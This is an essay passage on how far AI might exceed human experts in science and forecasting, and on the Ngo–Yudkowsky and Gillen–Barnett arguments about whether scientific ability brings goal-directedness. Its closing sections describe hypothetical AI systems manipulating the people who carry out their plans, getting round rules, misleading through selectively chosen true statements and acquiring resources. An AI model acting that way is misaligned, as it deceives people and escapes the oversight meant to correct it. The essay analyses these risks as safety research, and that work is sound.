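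The second lesson applies to the mathematics of 2026. If a person had proved the Riemann hypothesis, we could safely assume they could also explain the main idea to a colleague, judge which related problems were worth attempting, and multiply two large numbers on paper. People have these abilities together because of how they learn mathematics, but we need to test an AI for each one separately. Li and colleagues note that language models have produced a major proof about the equations of fluid flow but failed at multiplication, though it was mostly older models that failed.

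## How far can AI go beyond what human experts show?

AI plays chess and Go better than any person. Those results don't show how far beyond people it can go in other kinds of work. That depends on what limits human experts. If the main limit is the small capacity of the human mind, a machine with a larger capacity should do much better. If the main limit is the task's unpredictability, a cleverer solver may gain very little.

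### How much a person can hold in mind

Experts often test a plan by imagining what would happen if they carried it out, as Klein's fire commanders did. Sotala reports Klein's finding that these mental simulations usually contain only around three causal factors and six transitions between states. Klein suspected that the limit comes from working memory, which temporarily holds the information a person is using.

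A small simulation can still be useful. Klein describes a professor who used only the rates of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict the results of Poland's switch from socialism to a market economy. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months, as the government shut unproductive industries, and to climb from under 1% to perhaps 10%. People with less expertise mentioned inflation and unemployment but did not work out how events would unfold, and their predictions mostly followed their politics.

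The professor was roughly right, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected. He thought the government had been less ruthless than it had promised, and plants that made a profit overall kept their worst departments open. He could have included the government's caution next time, but every new factor multiplies the number of cases to consider. If each can go either of two ways, three factors give eight combinations and ten give 1,024.

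Working memory also seems to affect how fast people learn. Child prodigies tend to have exceptional working memories. Children who already play one instrument learn a second one faster, probably in part because they can read music without effort and have more attention left for the new instrument.

### What a larger capacity might add

Sotala expects a machine could get past these limits. Scientists already run computer models with thousands of variables, and an AI that could bring its general knowledge into a simulation of that size could follow many more causes than a person can. It could also keep the simulation explicit, so it could find and correct the faulty assumption after a wrong prediction.

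Another possible advantage is parallel attention. A person who breaks off to research one part of a question may lose sight of the whole, or spend too long on something unimportant. An AI could give each part to a separate process, while a main process combined the results and decided which parts deserved more work. Sotala adapts this idea from LIDA, a computer model of the mind in which pieces of code compete for attention and only one group wins at a time. In his version, every group that seemed relevant enough would proceed and share what it learned with the others.

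Sotala points out that if someone simulated a human brain on a computer, adding memory to the computer would not enlarge the brain's working memory, which limits how many things it can think about at once. People's working memories may differ partly in how well they shut out irrelevant information. Similarly, a language model that can take in a whole book may still fail to connect two facts from different chapters.

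Forecasting is a good test of Sotala's argument because it requires people to weigh many causes at once and the results are easy to score.

### How to score a forecast

In November 2014 a forecaster considered whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production. The country had large reserves, so it could tolerate low prices for a while, but it needed higher prices to pay for its social spending. It might also think cuts would be futile, since American drilling and weak global demand were driving prices down. The forecaster concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." Saudi Arabia did not support the cuts, which shocked many experts.

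The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. As *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains, it is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. The Saudi forecast gave 80% to no cuts and 20% to cuts, so its score was

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.5. If Saudi Arabia had backed the cuts, the same forecast would have scored 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Some researchers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every score.

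A single score depends heavily on luck, so forecasters need to be judged on their averages. If someone gives many events an 80% chance and 80% of them happen, their average score will be 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Their probabilities are exactly right, but to get a better average they would need information that distinguishes the events that will happen from those that won't.

### The superforecasters

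The Saudi forecast came from one of the superforecasters, a group of amateurs who did unusually well in a competition that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. One group, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers worldwide.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report that training in probability and working in teams made the volunteers more accurate in the first two years. The project also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters together in elite teams, and they became the superforecasters. In *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that the training module, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores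 by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments, and that cognitive ability and practice each made a largely separate contribution.

Some of the top 2% of forecasters had presumably been lucky, and lucky people tend to fall back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that, two years in a row, the superforecasters did not fall back, which is good evidence of skill.

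Sotala reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the project's other forecasters. That is roughly the difference between being right 85% of the time and 75% of the time, with confidence to match. Sotala puts the superforecasters' score at the end of the second year at 0.07, which is probably too low. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that the best individual forecaster among 2,800 volunteers scored 0.14 that year. Sotala's figure may come from the version of the Brier scale that counts only one outcome. Even on a single scale, scores from different years are hard to compare because the questions change.

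The superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away. They may have done about 30% better than professional analysts who had access to secret intelligence, but this claim comes from an unnamed participant who spoke to a journalist, and the intelligence agencies have never confirmed it.

Tetlock and Gardner describe how one superforecaster, Bill Flack, considered whether scientists would find traces of the poison polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Flack began with the chemistry, because polonium decays quickly and Arafat had been dead for years. After reading a Swiss team's report, he was satisfied that scientists could still detect it. Then he listed how it could have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, or someone might have contaminated the body after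 his death to incriminate Israel. Each extra possibility made a positive result more likely. So did having two European teams test the remains, because only one had to find polonium.

Flack clearly considered more than three factors. But Sotala thinks remarks such as "feels no-ish" suggest that superforecasters combined their factors by intuition rather than running one large simulation in which the factors affected each other. He takes this as a sign that a machine could do better. Even small refinements seem to improve forecasts, since superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them to the nearest 5%.

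### AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a continuing test called ForecastBench. In late 2024, the median forecast from members of the public still beat every language model. A year later it had fallen to 22nd place, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, scoring 0.081 to its 0.101 (lower is better).

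In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but their figures were lower, at 14 to 16%.

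Cassi AI's system works much like the AI that Sotala imagined ten years earlier. It divides each question into smaller ones, searches for up-to-date information on each, filters out irrelevant or old results, and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces a final probability. So a version of parallel attention works, but so far it has brought AI level with the best human forecasters rather than far ahead of them.

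Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even this in *Not So Fast* (2026), objecting that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. They worked largely alone then and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. The institute acknowledges in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the newest models and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were.

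Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. When the institute showed the market prices to GPT-4.5, an earlier model, the model's forecasts matched them almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994. However, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had seen and found that none, including the human superforecasters, clearly beat those prices. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system both came close.

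Good Judgment cites the US central bank's interest rate decision in September 2025 as an example of people beating the market. Superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut. The market's probability was in the low 90s, and the forecast from an AI system that the *Financial Times* was testing dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but it would take many more decisions to tell good judgement from overconfidence. Saying 100% instead of 90% improved their Brier score by just 0.02, and would have worsened it by 0.38 if the bank had left rates alone.

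The forecasting site Metaculus has a more current comparison. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as AI "bots", and the site scores a team of the ten best bots against them. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the history of these scores.

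| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in summer 2026 was far too small to show that the professionals were really better. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so the best people probably still have a slight advantage over the best single system.

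Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but he now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and for one question an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, the AI forecasters have matched people's accuracy partly by a different method, as chess programs did.

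AI is less impressive at conditional forecasts, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that AI had done significantly worse on these than on ordinary forecasts about a year earlier, and that the researchers he spoke to thought it was still behind top superforecasters. This matters for science because anyone choosing an experiment wants to know what would happen if they ran it. The Forecasting Research Institute is now studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

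People and AI have both been bad at forecasting AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. A 5% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 1.805, close to the worst possible. Remembering many past cases may not help a forecaster much when the past is a poor guide.

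### Does the world limit prediction?

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, argued in 2016 that intelligence has a limit because intelligent decisions depend on prediction. Small errors in a model accumulate, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially the further ahead one looks. Past a certain time, he wrote, "further computational power doesn't help you".

An AI could be vastly better than people at modelling the weather and still be unable to say whether it will rain in three months, because errors in a forecast grow exponentially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the errors double every day and that a forecast is useless once they are about a thousand times as large as they were at the start. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the forecast is good for about ten days. Each time meteorologists make their measurements a thousand times more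 precise, they can forecast only about ten days further.

History may be even less predictable. Kahneman and Klein point out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao might each have been conceived as a girl. The twentieth century would then have gone very differently, but nobody could have said how. Forecasters predict political events up to about a year away reasonably well, but their accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years.

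In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to beat people by a wide margin in relatively few real tasks, mainly ones like chess, where speed matters. They think people are already close to the "irreducible error" in many fields, meaning the error that remains however good the forecaster is. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

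*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists this prediction among those that have already failed or soon will. That seems premature, because AI has caught up with the best forecasters but not meaningfully beaten them. One would expect a tie if both were close to the limit, but one would also expect a tie for a while if AI were on its way past people to a much higher limit.

The Brier score makes it hard to tell these apart. If 80% of a set of events happen and the best possible forecaster gives each one 80%, that forecaster averages 0.32. Someone who gives each one 70% averages 0.34. In general, giving a probability *q* when the best available one is *p* adds only 2(*q* − *p*)² to the average score, so forecasters who are ten percentage points off on every question would look almost as good as the best possible ones. Nobody knows *p* for a real election, so the best evidence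 will be whether AI's scores keep improving over the next few years or level off where people's did.

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are near them. The limits also depend on the forecaster's knowledge and instruments. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology supplied useful signs to look for. By 2015, simple statistical methods could describe people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly better than their friends could, and Sotala expects a more sophisticated system to learn more from the same data.

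He also thinks people exaggerate how much prediction an intelligent agent needs. A chess player can't work out a winning plan before the first move, but a good one still beats a novice by responding better to whatever happens. Tetlock and Gardner make a similar point about rare, unexpected events. Superforecasters may be unable to foresee something like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but once it has happened they can forecast whether the United States will threaten the Taliban and whether the Taliban will give in. An AI that could do this faster than everyone else would have an advantage even if it hadn't foreseen the event either.

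### Which tasks have headroom?

How much room there is to outperform the best people varies a great deal from task to task. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, tries to sort tasks by this headroom in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" means the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster.) Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but does not think this is obvious.

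Some tasks leave little room for AI to improve on people because people already do them almost perfectly. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses. Forks are also nearly as good as they can be, so a machine that designed them twice as fast would add little to their value. Other tasks leave little room because they are too hard for anyone. Grace thinks, for example, that AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

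AI should have more room to surpass human experts where people are slow or use clumsy methods. Before calculators existed, someone could have guessed that a machine would be much better at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in their heads and nothing about arithmetic requires that limit. Grace notices that when she thinks about economies, she borrows her intuitions about flowing water. A mind with intuitions suited to economics might do much better, though we can't be sure until somebody builds one.

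In competitive work, being better than one's rivals is useful however skilled everyone already is. A slightly better lawyer can win more cases, but if both sides hire one, neither is better off. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, see such competition as a reason to expect ever more capable AI. In their example, if one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other needs an AI that can beat it, which is a harder task.

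Jenner and Treutlein do not think it matters that some tasks lack headroom. They argue that people will keep building more powerful systems as long as some valuable tasks have plenty, and that AI could be dangerous if it were far better than people at only a few things, such as gaining control of resources. That is a fair answer to Grace, who was discussing whether AI might overpower humanity. But it doesn't help predict how good AI will be at a particular science, which depends on what limits that science.

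Grace considers what would happen if many tasks had little room for improvement. Science might have a brief golden age, after which progress would be very fast only in fields where thinking had been the main obstacle. Medicine would not be one of them, presumably because it takes time to see whether patients recover. Sotala also thinks physics would probably need new experiments, but that in many fields an AI could learn a lot from existing records, much as chess players study old games by guessing each of a grandmaster's moves and then checking the guess. An AI could do this with a great many records at once.

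Evolution also gives some reason to think that the best human minds are not the best possible. Sotala lists several constraints on the brain, including the size of the birth canal, the energy brain tissue consumes, and how fast nerves carry signals. These constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level they allow.

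### How far is it from an average person to Einstein?

Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that people misjudge the range of possible intelligence by picturing a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale also includes mice and chimpanzees, and it leaves a great deal of space above Einstein. On this scale the village idiot and Einstein almost touch, because all humans have nearly the same brain. If this is right, AI might take a long time to reach the level of the village idiot and then pass Einstein soon afterwards.

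Yudkowsky supports this picture with evidence from evolution, which Sotala summarises. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but chimpanzees can't do science. Yudkowsky argues that if size were all that mattered, evolution could have made the change quickly, so it must also have improved how the brain works. Fairly small improvements in design may therefore make an enormous difference in ability.

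Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow, and she uses chess to show why. On the Elo rating scale, a player 400 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. The gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points. She puts the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random at somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points, based on estimates that chess enthusiasts have posted online. So the gap between good and bad human players may be as large as the gap between a bad player and one with no skill.

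The two pictures differ partly because Yudkowsky's is about brains and Grace's is about performance. Einstein's brain could have been nearly the same as anyone else's and still produced far better physics. Grace also points out that some of the changes that separated people from chimpanzees may have helped mainly with communication, in which case a similar improvement in a machine might not make it better at thinking on its own.

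The time machines take to cross the human range matters most for predicting AI, and it has varied. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion about forty years later, in 1997. In forecasting, AI went from worse than the public's median forecast to roughly level with superforecasters in under two years. Grace's example shows that the human range can be wide, but AI may still cross a wide range quickly when it is improving fast.

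### What happened to mathematically gifted children

Another way to estimate what greater intelligence could achieve is to see whether extra intelligence still helps among the most intelligent people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 talented people whom researchers identified between 1972 and 1997, mostly by giving university entrance tests to children of about 12. Sotala collects the study's published comparisons of people within the top 1% for ability.

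| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | not given | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

Even among people who were exceptionally able as children, those with higher scores went on to achieve more. The difference was greatest for the rarest achievement. People in the highest quarter were 1.6 times as likely as those in the lowest quarter to get a doctorate, but more than seven times as likely to get tenure at a leading university. Sotala infers that extra intelligence keeps helping throughout the human range.

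This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence stops mattering above some threshold. But it doesn't show how much of the difference intelligence caused. A child with a very high score may get better teachers, more encouragement and a place at a more famous university, all of which make tenure more likely. Factors other than ability may also matter a great deal, since even in the top quarter, 97% did not get tenure at a top-50 university, though many of them presumably never wanted it.

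Extending the trend to AI is riskier still. The study compares only people, who all have human working memories and lifespans. The data don't show whether the benefits continue, speed up or fade beyond the most gifted person in the study.

Grace finds that intelligence makes less difference to money and power than to patents. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is useful but not life-changing. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. Very capable people often become rich by displaying their abilities, as writers and comedians do, rather than by using their intelligence to make shrewd decisions, which one might have expected to pay even better.

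Her evidence and Sotala's are compatible. Intelligence seems to matter much more for discovering things than for getting one's way, which also depends on allies, money and trust. Human expertise is therefore better evidence that a superintelligent AI would make discoveries than that it would gain power.

### One mind or many?

Differences between individual scientists may matter less than they seem to. Chapman suspects that breakthroughs depend on unusual social circles, and Grace argues more broadly that human success comes from sharing knowledge. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and from banks, the internet and everything else that lets strangers cooperate.

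We should not expect an AI slightly better than one scientist to outdo science as a whole. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived, worked on it. Grace thinks people often confuse what one person can do with what a society can do when they imagine that an AI a little smarter than a person could invent weapons a little better than humanity's. She puts the error at a factor of about a hundred thousand.

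She allows for an exception. Suppose we could grade mathematical problems by difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level nine but nobody can solve one at level ten. Then humanity as a whole can't solve one either, however many mathematicians it has. An AI only slightly better than the best individual could then surpass everyone at once. The Riemann hypothesis may be such a problem, at least for now. Building a bomb was different because most of the work could be divided among people of ordinary ability.

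One reply is that AI doesn't have to work alone. A company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a model, and each copy starts out knowing everything the original learned in training. Grace largely accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at using humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If she is right, the importance of communities would be a reason to expect more of AI, though it would still be a reason to expect less of a single brilliant system working alone.

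Copies working together tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's squared error averages 1. If a hundred forecasters make independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, the squared error of their average forecast is 0.01. If half of each forecaster's squared error comes from a mistake they all share, the squared error of the average forecast is about 0.5 (0.5 + 0.5/100), and adding more forecasters hardly reduces it. Shared mistakes may also have slowed Dunbar's laboratory of *E. coli* specialists, which took far longer than a more varied group to solve the same problem.

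The Metaculus results also suggest that having many forecasters is not enough. In summer 2026 the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points. The weaker bots presumably lowered the team's score, so this is not a direct test of identical copies. Good human teams share information and argue, which is different from averaging everyone's answers. In the Good Judgment Project, teams had Brier scores 0.05 to 0.10 better than individuals with comparable training in the first year, and 0.02 to 0.08 better in the second.

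Some of what a human community knows is also hard to copy. People learn customs and skills by working alongside others, and a factory is the product of much thought that nobody has written down. Grace adds that a person's power depends on what other people allow them to do. If AI systems can't own property or sign contracts, and the income from their work goes to their owners, even a very capable group of them may gain little from its discoveries.

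Jenner and Treutlein would answer that such obstacles only delay progress, because people will keep building more AI systems and making them more capable. They may be right, but a community of AIs would still need physical work done. Most of the people on the Manhattan Project built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. A million copies of von Neumann might have designed those plants better and sooner, but people would still have had to build them.

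## Does the ability to do science bring goals about the world with it?

Besides thinking, great scientists raise money, recruit colleagues, argue with rivals and keep projects going for years because they want them to succeed. If science requires this kind of drive, goal-directedness is a task-driven trait, and an AI that matches the best scientists will have it too. But if scientists pursue goals mainly because they are human, an AI might make great discoveries without trying to change anything.

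Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in two online conversations in September 2021, which they later published. Ngo hoped that an AI with great scientific ability and little ambition could help people work out how to make later AIs safe. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to give that much help would already be dangerous. He asked readers not to treat any single point as his main reason, because he mostly talked about whatever the other person found hard to accept.

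### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo began by distinguishing an AI's ability to solve intellectual problems from its ability to achieve outcomes in the world. He thought that a system trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so it could understand the world better than any person and still be less of an agent. He saw GPT-3 as some evidence for this, because it could do various reasoning tasks but did not stay on task for long.

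Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not, with a few changes, drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Developers might manage to train the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but never showing it a blue car would not be enough to keep it from being able to drive one. He thought that proving theorems and manipulating people also have more in common than most people realise.

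Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Proving theorems didn't help our ancestors have more children. Evolution favoured people who were good at things like chipping stone handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to do mathematics and build nuclear power plants. The brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, so people must design cars with abilities that also serve other purposes. Yudkowsky added that human mathematics is full of goals, since mathematicians try to prove smaller results on the way to a theorem.

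His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People do mathematics and science with general abilities that evolution built for other purposes, such as making tools and dealing with other people.
2. Those abilities include searching for actions that will bring about a chosen result.
3. The first AIs that can do deep science will do it with similarly general abilities.
4. Therefore, those AIs will also be able to pursue outcomes outside science, unless their developers find some unusual way to prevent it.

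The argument depends mostly on the claim that the first AIs to do deep science will use general abilities. Human evolution shows that general abilities are one way to do deep science, but not that they are the only way or the easiest way for a machine. Chess, for example, turned out to allow several very different methods. Yudkowsky allowed for other ways. He thought that somebody who understood minds well enough could build almost any kind, but that current training methods would probably find the general kind first.

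Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining what science and taking power have in common, and suggested that people who don't know will predictably think the two are more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, because abilities that people always have together may seem inseparable. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything that can see can also hear. So our ignorance about minds doesn't favour either side.

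The conclusion is also only about ability. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a system that could drive a blue car may never drive one, but he worried that once an AI has the ability, very little has to go wrong for the AI to use it.

### Einstein before a conqueror

Ngo drew the opposite lesson from evolution. Human brains, he said, "have been optimised very little for doing science", but evolution had selected for the pursuit of power for a very long time. Our ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings, in groups where power brought advantages. Genes also carry little of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn it again. Ngo thought this had made people more flexible and more goal-directed, and Yudkowsky agreed. Developers, however, can copy everything a neural network has learned, so AI training lacks the pressure that came from relearning.

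Ngo's argument is as follows:

1. Evolution selected people strongly for gaining power and hardly at all for doing science.
2. Developers can train an AI mostly on science and mathematics and hardly at all on gaining power.
3. Training makes a large difference to which tasks a mind does well, even when the tasks share some underlying abilities.
4. Therefore, an AI can reach Einstein's level at science well before it reaches a comparable level at taking power.

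This depends mainly on how much difference specialised training can make. Yudkowsky broadly accepted the conclusion, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far an AI could get in science before it became good at taking power.

Both could be partly right, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that skill at a task is the sum of general ability and specialised skill. A great scientist has 60 points of general ability and 10 points of specialised skill at science, for a total of 70 at science. Evolution has also given the scientist 30 points of specialised skill at gaining power, for a total of 90 at gaining power.

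An AI might instead have no specialised skill at gaining power. If training can give it 50 points of specialised skill at science, it needs only 20 points of general ability to match the scientist, so it scores 20 at gaining power. If training can give it only 15 points, it needs 55 points of general ability and scores 55. In both cases the AI matches the scientist while it is still much worse than a person at gaining power. But if it then improves to 110 at science through general ability alone, it scores 60 at gaining power in the first case and 95 in the second, which is more than the human's 90.

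So the two men disagreed mostly about how far beyond people an AI could go before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He observed that John von Neumann, who worked on mathematics and engineering, also had opinions about politics. But Paul Erdős was also one of the great mathematicians of the century, and he owned little more than he could carry in a suitcase. People at that level seem to vary a good deal in how much they want to run things.

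### The shallow mind

Yudkowsky made an exception for some theorems. He imagined that aliens had promised to save the world in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and their sum. The proof would only have to pass a check by computer. He said that a "shallow mind" might then work, one that memorised a huge number of fairly simple proof patterns by playing against itself. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but memorising so many patterns and searching deeply might be enough. He wasn't sure this would succeed, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

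This is a large concession, because an AI could then prove at least one theorem beyond human reach without the general abilities in his main argument. Ngo had hoped for a more impressive AI that understood mathematics, and perhaps some of the sciences, *more* deeply than people do, but understood little else.

Yudkowsky thought that science would be harder than theorem-proving to do in a shallow way. A computer can check a proof, but people usually have to understand a scientific result to judge it. An AI scientist also needs hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model the world, which a theorem-prover might not have to do. Choosing an experiment also involves planning. The scientist looks for one whose result depends on which hypothesis is true, and so is already choosing actions for their effects.

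An AI could do some science without planning experiments, such as analysing data from a particle collider that it had neither designed nor run. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be less dangerous than planning experiments, though more dangerous than mathematics. Ngo thought that an AI could have only a little ability to plan, depending on its training. He imagined one trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the results, but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because its training had never rewarded a long memory.

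Yudkowsky replied that such limits may not hold. As he recalled, researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on passages of about 380 tokens and found that it could handle about 4,000. He would not have been surprised by another tenfold increase.

The best evidence for Ngo's view at the time was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Biologists had worked on that problem for decades. Yudkowsky had long expected a superintelligence to solve it, but admitted he could not have predicted that a system less generally intelligent than a person would do so by 2021. AlphaFold did valuable science without any sign of having goals. However, it had thousands of known protein shapes to learn from and only one kind of question to answer. Yudkowsky doubted that designing tiny machines out of proteins was the same sort of problem.

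### A planner with no plans of its own

Ngo then suggested that making a plan is different from trying to carry it out. Suppose an AI receives a description of an imaginary situation and a goal, and writes down the best way to reach the goal. It has to reason about consequences, but it isn't trying to bring any about.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a real difference, and that such an AI would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he pointed out that anyone could describe the real world to it as if it were imaginary and then follow its plan, without the AI acquiring any new desire. In his view the danger comes from the work itself, because a plan that succeeds despite obstacles steers the world towards an outcome, no matter who devises it or carries it out.

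Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if the AI was designing molecular machines, 1% of its effort would be enough to kill those people.

That may be a good reason to be careful with a planner. But if a planner becomes dangerous when somebody gives it a goal, then scientific ability makes it easier to achieve goals that come from somewhere else, such as a user or a flaw in training, and doesn't bring goals with it. In that case, studying what drives scientists won't tell us what the AI will pursue.

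### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett, two AI safety researchers, made a related argument in 2024 that does not depend on human evolution. They start from the nature of large research projects, such as the Manhattan Project or a search for a cure for cancer:

1. Nobody knows in advance which steps will work, so people can specify the task only by its outcome. For cancer, this might be a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.
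2. The project will meet many different obstacles that nobody can foresee.
3. An AI can't have memorised a response to every possible obstacle, so it has to work out responses as it goes, by considering which ones still lead to the outcome.
4. Therefore, an AI that can complete the project will behave roughly like an agent pursuing that outcome.

Experiments illustrate the point about memorised responses. Suppose a project needs 30 experiments in a row, each with two possible results, and the best next experiment depends on all the results so far. A complete plan written in advance would have over a billion branches (2³⁰). A researcher who keeps the aim in mind and thinks again after each result makes only 30 decisions.

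Gillen and Barnett also argue that the AI would have to decide for itself what to learn. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate quantities too hard to calculate exactly. Nobody could have taught them the technique beforehand. If a person had to notice each gap in an AI's knowledge and arrange the training to fill it, research would go at little more than human speed.

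They do not claim that such an AI would pursue its goal perfectly or at any cost. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, just as a walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from a hard one. An AI can also follow rules while it pursues an outcome, but they expect simple rules to fail because an AI that is good at getting round obstacles may get round the rules too. For example, an AI that is forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make.

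The argument fits what Dunbar saw in biology laboratories, where surprising results were normal. An AI that could run such a laboratory would probably have to keep track of the outcome it was working toward.

But it shows only that the AI would pursue the project's outcome while working on it. A chess program also responds to whatever its opponent does, yet it doesn't pursue any outcome outside the game. We need a further claim about which goals training produces to conclude that an AI would pursue other outcomes, or would keep pursuing this one after people told it to stop. Gillen and Barnett argue separately that training fixes an AI's goals very imprecisely, but that claim doesn't depend on what research requires.

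The argument also assumes that the AI runs the project. People could instead set the aim, decide what to do after each result, and ask an AI only for explanations and predictions. Gillen and Barnett answer that this would be much slower. That is a good reason to expect developers to choose to build goal-directed AI scientists, even though science doesn't require it.

### Does the argument prove too much?

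An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also leads to plainly false conclusions. Ngo made this objection in an online discussion that followed his exchange with Yudkowsky, about why goal-directedness seems, confusingly, to turn up everywhere.

It started from a version of Yudkowsky's argument by the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagined a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each was to work. He thought most of the plans that would work would involve pursuing outcomes and acquiring resources, and that most would also harm people in some way, because human values are complicated and a plan can easily ignore some of them. Even an AI that only wrote plans would therefore tend to write dangerous ones.

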